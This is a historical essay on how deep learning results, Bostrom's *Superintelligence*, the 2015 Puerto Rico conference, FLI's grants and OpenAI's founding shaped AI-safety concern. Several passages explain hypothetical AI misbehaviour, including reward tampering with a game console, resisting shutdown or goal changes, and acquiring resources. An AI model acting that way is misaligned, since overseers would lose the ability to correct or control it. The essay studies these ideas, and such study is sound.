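DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every Atari game, and gave the program, DQN, no information about bullets, balls or aliens. About twenty years earlier, a neural network had reached superhuman strength at backgammon by playing itself, but similar attempts at chess and Go were less successful, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case. The Atari results were evidence against that view. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent that could go from raw pixels to actions across many tasks. Stuart Russell said of it, "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed" (Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015).

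DQN also made the value alignment problem concrete, because it chose its actions to maximize a single number. It could act only within the game, but Russell pointed out that a machine able to act outside the game might tamper with the console to raise its score.

DQN was a general method, but DeepMind trained a separate copy of the network for each game, so no single trained player was general. Russell noted that DQN failed at games that require planning many steps ahead, such as those where the player must fetch a key to unlock a door. *Learning to Play* dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

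### Failures to study

Deep networks also failed in ways that few people had expected. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice could completely change a network's answer. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. The same pictures often fooled other networks, even ones with a different design or different training data.

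*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took this as a sign that even very accurate classifiers were "not learning the true underlying concepts". It also pointed out that much simpler, linear classifiers have the same weakness, and that no model had yet resisted these attacks without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures. Researchers are still trying to explain the problem, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

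Such failures are hard to diagnose because a deep network's learned features are spread across millions of numbers. The 2013 paper also cast doubt on the hope that each unit in a network would correspond to a separate, recognisable property of the picture. Researchers therefore couldn't check what a network had learned simply by inspecting it.

This gave people working on AI safety something to experiment on. Much of their earlier work had concerned machines that didn't exist, but now they had real systems that passed their tests without learning quite what their makers intended. A system that seems to have learned what people want could fail in a similar way. Still, a mislabelled panda is evidence that a system is unreliable, and concluding that a machine could escape human control takes a good deal of further argument.

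### More researchers and more money

These successes attracted people. The ImageNet contest had 21 teams in its first three years combined, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Karnofsky, who had spoken to machine learning researchers, described a fairly rapid influx into the field and fast-growing attendance at NIPS, one of its main conferences. Companies were also hiring researchers from universities. Sutskever was at the University of Toronto in 2012 and at Google by 2014, and Andrew Ng went from Stanford to Google and then to the Chinese search company Baidu.

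Karnofsky also listed six major laboratories that had started since 2010: DeepMind, which Google bought for $500 million, Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, Vicarious and OpenAI. Vicarious had reportedly raised $72 million, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. He thought this growth might make experts' forecasts too cautious, since someone extrapolating from past progress could forget how much smaller the field used to be. OpenAI is an example of both the growth of deep learning and the growth of concern about it, which shows how hard the two are to separate.

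### Who became more worried?

Russell is the best-documented example of a researcher who became more worried because of these results. In March 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that only two or three problems of the kind that defeated DQN might remain, and that he saw no clear major obstacle to human-level AI after those. But the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, already had a section called "What if we do succeed?". He suspected that other researchers had ignored the question because success seemed too far away. The recent results made success look closer, which made his old concern more urgent.

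Demis Hassabis had also been concerned before his laboratory's best-known results. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes him saying that he and his co-founders had felt "for a long time" that people must use AI responsibly, so their concern cannot have come from the success of the Atari player.

Among donors, Karnofsky comes closest to having been persuaded by deep learning. He thought most past progress in AI had come from specialised methods, and he saw deep learning as evidence that progress could come from a few general ones. This was part of his case for at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. But he also relied heavily on long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many other donors could have read the same papers, but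 Karnofsky had friends who could tell him which ones were important. His example suggests that personal connections played a part as well as technical progress.

### Specialists who were not worried

Andrew Ng, who had helped build this technology, drew the opposite conclusion. On 27 February 2015, one day after *Nature* published the Atari paper, Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) reposted an interview with him. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars: it might matter in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now.

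Ng's reasons were partly technical. He saw no realistic path from existing software to a machine that turns evil, and thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. As evidence, he cited translation programs, which had processed nearly all the available texts in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that. Ng concluded that humans learn in a very different way. He was more worried that machines would take people's jobs.

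AlphaGo's match didn't immediately change Ng's mind. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the Mars comparison on 9 March 2016, the day of the first game against Lee. In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he called AI "still very limited". He argued that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and by that standard the Atari player counted for little.

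People on the same project could disagree. Ng and Amodei both worked on Deep Speech 2, a Baidu system on Dewey's list that beat trained humans on three of four transcription tests in late 2015. A few months later, Amodei's views were helping persuade Open Philanthropy that transformative AI might come within 20 years.

Other specialists had different objections. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed researchers in 2016 and found that 67.5% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, which he called beyond the foreseeable horizon. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led Facebook's AI research, argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand that it was causing people problems.

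Karnofsky replied that Ng might well be right about some forms of advanced AI, but said he had found no systematic argument for such long timescales. In 2019, Russell answered the Mars comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading because companies were already investing heavily in more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

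Russell replied to LeCun that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off. He told Brooks that a machine might know people objected and still give their objections no weight. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe added that Bostrom's case for concern had never depended on a breakthrough being near. In November 2016 Etzioni apologised for quoting a personal insult against Bostrom. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still disagreed with many details of the argument.

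The replies are convincing on timing, because a distant danger can still need early work. They are less convincing on Ng's point that people learn from far less data than machines, although Russell agreed that important pieces were missing and disagreed mainly about how many. Ng's claim that nobody could work on the problem productively was weaker. Russell was already studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. A household robot that saw its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner values coffee. Ng himself had published one of the first papers on the technique, with Russell, in 2000.

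## What had books, warnings and the Puerto Rico conference achieved before AlphaGo?

The argument that advanced AI could be dangerous is decades older than the deep learning results of the 2010s. Until 2014 it circulated mainly among small groups such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. By September 2015, a month before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a widely discussed book had made the argument, several famous people supported it, and 37 teams had won grants to study it or related problems. Deep learning was advancing quickly in the same months, which may have made people more willing to listen.

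### The argument for AI risk

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that was better than people at every such task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues started from Good's idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, aimed to prevent an intelligence explosion from causing a catastrophe.

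Good's scenario doesn't explain why a very capable machine would do any harm. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully. For example, a machine might always take whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. By the reasoning in Russell's reply to LeCun, it would try to avoid being destroyed, because that would mean fewer paperclips. It would have the same reason to resist any change to its goal, and to gather money, materials and computing power, which are useful for making paperclips and for almost anything else. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". He expected them, including a drive towards self-improvement, in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless its builders deliberately counteracted them.

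In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people judging the danger of AI tend to think they understand it much better than they do, and so may dismiss its risks too early.

### What *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, made the case at book length. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes it as clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it. Most earlier work had appeared in conference papers, edited collections and books by journalists. Few of the book's central ideas were new, but Bostrom separated the steps of the argument, so readers could see much more easily where they might disagree.

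One step is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent as clever as Einstein could care only about counting blades of grass. If that is right, high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will be kind. Another step, the instrumental convergence thesis, refines Omohundro's drives. It holds that agents with very different final goals still have reason to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent and acquire resources. A powerful machine with a carelessly worded goal would therefore be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI that is told to keep people "safe and happy" and might respond by sealing everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

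Bostrom also tried to say how fast a machine might improve. He treated the rate of improvement as effort divided by difficulty:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the "optimization power" applied to improving it, and *R* is its "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve further. At first *O* comes from human researchers. Bostrom suggested that a system might pass a crossover point, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. If *O* then grows in proportion to *I* while *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom thought a faster rise was a serious possibility and might put one project far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world, though he didn't rule out slow progress.

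Critics disputed nearly every part of this picture. Hanson objected that intelligence is a collection of many skills, with no single place to improve it. Katja Grace, who worked at MIRI, looked at other technologies and found surprisingly little evidence that more funding leads to much faster progress, which weakens the link between *O* and growth. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought *R* might rise steeply. He suggested that machines could hit a "wall" of complexity that human intelligence may also face, which might explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their larger brains. He called all such views informed guesses.

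Brundage agreed that Bostrom hadn't settled the matter, and thought the book offered too few concrete policies. But he thought it had demolished what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", that nobody needs to take the risks of AI seriously yet. He also complained that many hostile articles only pointed out how limited AI was at the time. That is a poor reply to Bostrom, because his argument never depended on dangerous machines arriving soon.

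### The warnings of 2014

The best-known early warning was a newspaper article published in May 2014, two months before the book. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* with Russell for The Independent, timed to a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They compared the lack of preparation to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and replying only that we'd leave the lights on. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and FLI. The article partly promoted organizations its writers were involved in, since Tegmark was FLI's president and Hawking advised both CSER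 and FLI.

The article cites self-driving cars, IBM Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri as evidence of rapid progress. Only the assistants owed much to deep learning, which they used for speech recognition. The article does not mention the Atari player that so impressed Russell, although DeepMind had described it five months earlier. The authors may have picked examples that newspaper readers would know, so the list is weak evidence of what had persuaded the authors.

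Musk's support brought more attention. He and Bill Gates recommended *Superintelligence*, and in October 2014 he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", according to socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). By January he was also an adviser to CSER. Most of the people issuing these warnings were non-specialists who already had connections to the groups working on AI risk. FLI next tried to win over AI specialists.

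### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and Tallinn paid for it. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists an organising committee that included DeepMind's three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. To encourage candour, FLI invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

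The programme gave half a day each to the economy, the law, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, with Legg and Yudkowsky on the panel. Attendees also had long breaks for discussion on the beach.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants at the Puerto Rico conference. The caption to the group photograph also names 79 people, so the caption is probably a complete list. At least a dozen came from the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and CSER, and DeepMind was also well represented. Musk and Sutskever, who would co-found OpenAI within the year, both attended. Most of the best-known figures in deep learning were absent, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng.

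Open Philanthropy later judged that the conference had attracted prominent people who had not previously shown interest in AI safety, and that it seemed to make many of them take the issue more seriously. Its programme officer Howie Lempel attended, so this impression is first-hand, though Open Philanthropy went on to fund FLI.

### What the open letter asked for

The conference led to an open letter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter calls for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and says "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories from AI and AI safety on 11 January, and by the end of the year there were more than 8,600. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who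 argued in 2016 that superintelligence was too distant to worry about.

People with such different views could all sign the letter because it committed them to so little. It doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or losing control of AI. One passage about AI's benefits, which begins by saying that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, comes almost word for word from the *Independent* article, but the letter leaves out the article's line about AI perhaps being the last event in human history. So although the researchers who signed very likely approved of work on AI safety, their signatures were very poor evidence that they accepted Bostrom's argument.

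The more worrying material was in an accompanying research agenda. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, began with near-term subjects such as unemployment, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. They then divided the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification** means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
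- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.
- **Security** means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

Near the end of the document, the drafters discussed Omohundro's and Bostrom's concerns about machines that resist being switched off or acquire resources. They recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. They gave no date or probability for human-level AI, and argued only that the chance of it was not negligible. They thought this was enough to justify a modest research budget, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

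*The future of artificial intelligence*, a blog post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, describes these priorities as a result of the conference. But drafting had probably begun earlier, since the bibliography gives 27 November 2014 as the access date for one website. The conference seems largely to have improved the agenda and won support for it.

### Musk's gift and the grants

On 15 January 2015 Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him as saying "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he said that he agreed with them. Musk had already given his own warning in October, before the letter existed, so the letter can't have caused his concern. It may well have determined when he gave the money, and persuaded him that good researchers would use it.

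FLI published its call for proposals a week later. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) is much blunter than the letter. It raises the possibility that machines could replace humans "perhaps altogether", and repeats the line about the last event in human history. The first round offered about $6 million. FLI excluded work aimed only at making AI more capable, and gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly exceeded its current abilities. It expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, economics and education.

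Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, about fifteen times what FLI awarded. Sixteen reviewers assessed the proposals. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million, including $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy had added to Musk's money. FLI's totals range from $6.5 million to $7.1 million, and the individual grants in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. The table lists some of the grants.

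| Recipient | Subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A strategic research centre for AI, joint with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment | $342,727 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting when AI systems fail | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Recognising unfamiliar situations | $200,000 |
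| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech | Predicting when a deep network will be wrong | $121,642 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic effects of AI | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Human oversight of autonomous systems | $50,000 |

Some projects took up the argument about badly chosen goals. Fallenstein's team planned simple mathematical models of agents that don't resist their programmers' corrections. Christiano proposed to study systems that do what a human operator would have told them to do if one had been involved, hoping to combine the safety of supervision with the speed of automation. Others addressed problems that AI systems already had. Dietterich wanted AI to behave cautiously when it met what he called "unknown unknowns", things its designers had never anticipated (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants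 Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

Bostrom's centre received more than a fifth of the money. Grants to the 32 research projects averaged about $149,000, and many covered up to three years. FLI had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) suggests that this advice may have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw.

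### What the grants produced

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself.

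The reviewers were less enthusiastic about the rest. They thought that eight grants within effective altruism, and at least some of the six policy and strategy projects, had gone to people or organisations who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. They had also become more concerned about researchers who relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. If many grantees did this, the count of 43 papers would overstate how much new research the programme caused. The review was not independent, because Dewey had helped to draft the research agenda and run the competition.

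The programme may have mattered more for its effect on other funders. An official at the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The reviewers also suspected a link to a military research programme on AI systems that explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence.

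### Did deep learning make the argument persuasive?

Some evidence suggests that progress in AI, especially deep learning, had already encouraged safety research before AlphaGo. The open letter gives progress as the reason that safety research was timely, and its list of successes starts with speech recognition and image classification, where deep learning had made the most difference. Some grantees gave similar reasons. One abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* cites software that plays Atari games as a reason to build ethical limits into AI. Another, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, begins by claiming that it is becoming "ever clearer" how people will build machines with human-level intelligence.

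But none of this singles out deep learning. The letter attributes AI's progress to statistical methods, shared theory, data and computing power, and its examples include walking robots and self-driving cars. The main text of the research agenda never uses the term "deep learning" and mentions neural networks only in passing. Of the 37 grants, only Li's has a deep network in its title, and Open Philanthropy thought the subject "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. If deep learning had been the main source of alarm, more of the money would probably have gone to studying it, even allowing for the strong applicants who withdrew.

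In 2008 and 2009, before deep learning's major successes, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman, both later helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable. The signatories of the 2015 letter called for much the same thing. On this evidence, mainstream researchers had changed their position only modestly in six years, while money and publicity had grown enormously. Deep learning and Bostrom's book may each explain some of that growth, but the grants programme also needed Tallinn to pay for the conference and Musk to pay for the research.

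Deep learning probably influenced Musk's gift indirectly. It helped convince researchers that safety work was timely, and Musk said he donated because they agreed on this. Kumar gives the same reason in an account of the grants. Deep learning seems less able to explain Bostrom's argument, whose central claims about goals and resources apply to a capable machine of any design.

AlphaGo's victories came too late to have influenced any of this, but DeepMind was already working on Go, and its unpublished progress might have had an influence. Hassabis spoke in Puerto Rico in the session on how and when human-level AI might arrive. Many speakers later posted their slides (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*), but the conference page links to none for Hassabis. Musk and Sutskever could have heard anything he said there about DeepMind's work.

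## Why was OpenAI founded?

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups. Greg Brockman recruited much of the first team, and Ilya Sutskever led the research. OpenAI's founding is unusually well documented because Musk, who left in 2018, sued in 2024, and many of the founders' private emails have since become public. The plan appears in them eight months before the public heard of AlphaGo, and Google, DeepMind's owner, is the rival to beat in the first message.

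### Altman's first proposals

Altman wrote publicly about AI risk before he had a laboratory to promote. He published two blog posts in early 2015, both reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on the second on 6 March. In the first, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thought such a machine might wipe people out without malice, because for most goals it could use resources that people are using.

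In his post *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate machine intelligence and did not propose to build it himself. He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. He suggested that beyond a certain point, developers might have to use computers cut off from any network and approve each round of a program's self-improvement.

In a footnote, Altman wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning had both done better than he expected, citing photo captions and a program that beat people at video games it had never seen before. The program was almost certainly DeepMind's Atari player, which *Nature* had featured about a week earlier. So a game-playing result from DeepMind may well have influenced one of OpenAI's founders, but it came a year before AlphaGo. Despite these results, Altman thought superhuman machines were probably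 still decades away.

In *Empire of AI*, her 2025 history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao suggests that Altman was echoing Musk's language to win him over. That is possible, since Musk had been issuing similar warnings for months. But Altman also thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for reading drafts, so he had at least discussed the subject with people who knew it well.

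By May his plan had changed. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

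Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people and try to create the first general AI, which it would use for "individual empowerment". Altman thought spreading the technology widely was the safest option, and he wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded Open Philanthropy. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

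Altman feared that one company would control AGI, but his plan gave the final say to five people, most of them billionaires. It also added a competitor to a race that he considered dangerous. He still wanted regulation, and told Musk that he would release a letter about it once the laboratory was under way.

### From plan to launch

In October, Altman told Musk that he had in mind an initial commitment of $100 million, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the trial exhibits. He hoped to secure Gates within a week but expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. He also proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he didn't want to fund something that went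 in the wrong direction. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in private that month, but The Verge's summary of the exchange gives no sign that either man knew.

On 20 November Altman proposed a non-profit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Its rules would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, and thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably work better. But in another email that month he favoured a purely charitable body. He seems to have been undecided about the legal structure, which became the main subject of the lawsuit.

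Musk proposed the name "Freemind" because it would suggest digital intelligence freely available to everyone, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The phrase refers to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else. Altman preferred "Axon" or something connected with Alan Turing. Musk also offered as much of his time as would be useful, even if it hurt SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he ought to act on it.

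The founders wrote the launch announcement largely to recruit researchers. Brockman told Musk on 22 November that the message mostly had to appeal to researchers, and Musk wrote on 8 December that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. The founders praised recent results in vision, translation and speech in the announcement, but this is weaker evidence that deep learning led to OpenAI because they were trying to impress the people who had produced such results.

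OpenAI and DeepMind competed for staff until the last hours before OpenAI's launch. On the morning of 11 December, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. He said DeepMind staff were cornering recruits at the NIPS conference, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes. At 12:15, 75 minutes before the announcement was due, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. Altman is the only source for DeepMind's plans, and he was asking Musk to approve higher salaries at the time. But the founders clearly believed the account, because they raised each team member's pay by $100,000 the day after the launch.

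### The billion dollars

OpenAI announced commitments of $1 billion, a figure Musk had suggested in an email of 22 November 2015. He wrote that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. OpenAI (2024) published the email in March 2024, after Musk sued. The table compares the announced commitments with the money that arrived.

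| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's original target | $100 million |
| Commitments announced in December 2015 | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2016 | About $13 million |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2017 | About $33 million |
| Given to the non-profit by Musk, as of March 2024 | Less than $45 million |
| Given to the non-profit by everyone else, as of March 2024 | More than $90 million |

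The non-profit therefore received roughly 14% of the announced sum in a little over eight years. The founders had said at the launch that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the first few years, so the low early figures alone don't show bad faith. But Brockman and Altman had planned for a tenth of the announced sum, and Musk chose the larger number for how it would sound.

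The laboratory still depended heavily on Musk. In February 2023 Altman texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", according to Fortune (2026). Altman was asking Musk to stop attacking OpenAI in public, so he had a reason to be generous, but Musk had not yet sued, so Altman had no legal reason to play down Musk's role. Without Musk, Altman might well have started some kind of AI laboratory at YC, but it would probably have been smaller and found it harder to recruit from Google.

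### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a more personal explanation when he testified on 28 April 2026. He said he had discussed AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who predicted it would bring utopia. When Musk objected that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the court that OpenAI owed its existence to that insult, as reported by Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that there was "no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

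Musk told a similar story in a television interview in 2023, before he sued, so he didn't invent it for the trial. But the quarrel is unlikely to have prompted the plan for the laboratory, whichever reported date is right. Roytburg places the conversation in 2015, and the New York Times has placed it at a party for Musk's 44th birthday, in July of that year. By then Altman had already proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the outline. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel in 2013, in which case two years passed before anyone suggested a laboratory.

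Musk's view of Larry Page could still explain why he agreed to Altman's proposal and was willing to pay so much. If he thought that Page, Google's co-founder, didn't mind machines replacing people, he would have found Altman's email of 25 May very persuasive. But Altman's proposals of May and June don't mention Page, and neither do Musk's short replies.

OpenAI's side described the founding differently. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle, started a rival company, xAI, and was now suing out of "sour grapes". Altman testified that OpenAI was founded partly because nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are" (KTVU, *Live updates*). He added that he almost hadn't started OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

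Musk and Altman both testified that they wanted to prevent anyone from having too much control over AGI, but each described the threat in a way that helped his case. Musk focused on Google and its co-founder. Altman spoke of any one person having control, which would include Musk, who had demanded control of OpenAI in 2017. In his email of 25 May 2015, Altman had named only Google.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, and Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

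### How far to trust the emails

The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them before they knew how OpenAI would turn out, while the witnesses were recalling events from more than ten years earlier, with billions of dollars at stake. Musk, for example, recalled in a 2023 post that he had given OpenAI about $100 million, but *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts his contribution at about $38 million.

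But the emails have their own bias. In 2015 Altman wanted Musk's money and name, and he knew what Musk feared. He might have said less about Google to someone else. Lawyers and the two sides also chose which emails to publish and blacked out some passages.

In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis might create one, but objected that Musk's proposed terms would let Musk become a dictator too. They risked losing their main donor by saying this, so they probably meant it and were not just flattering him. Musk had given much the same reason on 27 April 2016, when a journalist asked for a comment. He wrote to an aide that no single company or person should control AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

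The founders also took safety seriously enough to design rules for it, such as the second key. But in the 2015 emails they discuss who will own and control AI much more than how to make it do what people want. For Musk in particular, the fear that DeepMind would gain a dangerous monopoly is hard to separate from a strong desire to beat DeepMind, and he could sincerely have felt both.

### Would openness make AI safer?

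OpenAI sought to prevent a monopoly by spreading the technology widely, and critics immediately objected that this could make things worse. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on the blog Slate Star Codex six days after the launch, describes a cheap nuclear device that anyone can build, but which usually blows up half the world if the builder makes a mistake. In this scenario, the authorities post instructions to every household to stop any one country from monopolising the device, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

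*Should AI Be Open?*, an essay reposted by the Future of Life Institute, was a reply to an interview that Musk and Altman had given to the journalist Steven Levy. Altman had compared AI to human society, in which most people are good and together can contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. The essay replies that both sides were treating such a machine like a microwave, as if the only question were who would use it. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent machine, giving more people the means to build one increases the chance of an accident.

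Hassabis made the same objection privately in an email to Musk on 2 January 2016. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no cure-all for safety and might increase the risk, and he linked to the Slate Star Codex essay. The sender's name was blacked out when the email first became public, but The Verge identifies him as Hassabis from the trial exhibit. Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI was meant to counter, so he had an interest in criticising the plan, but that does not weaken his argument.

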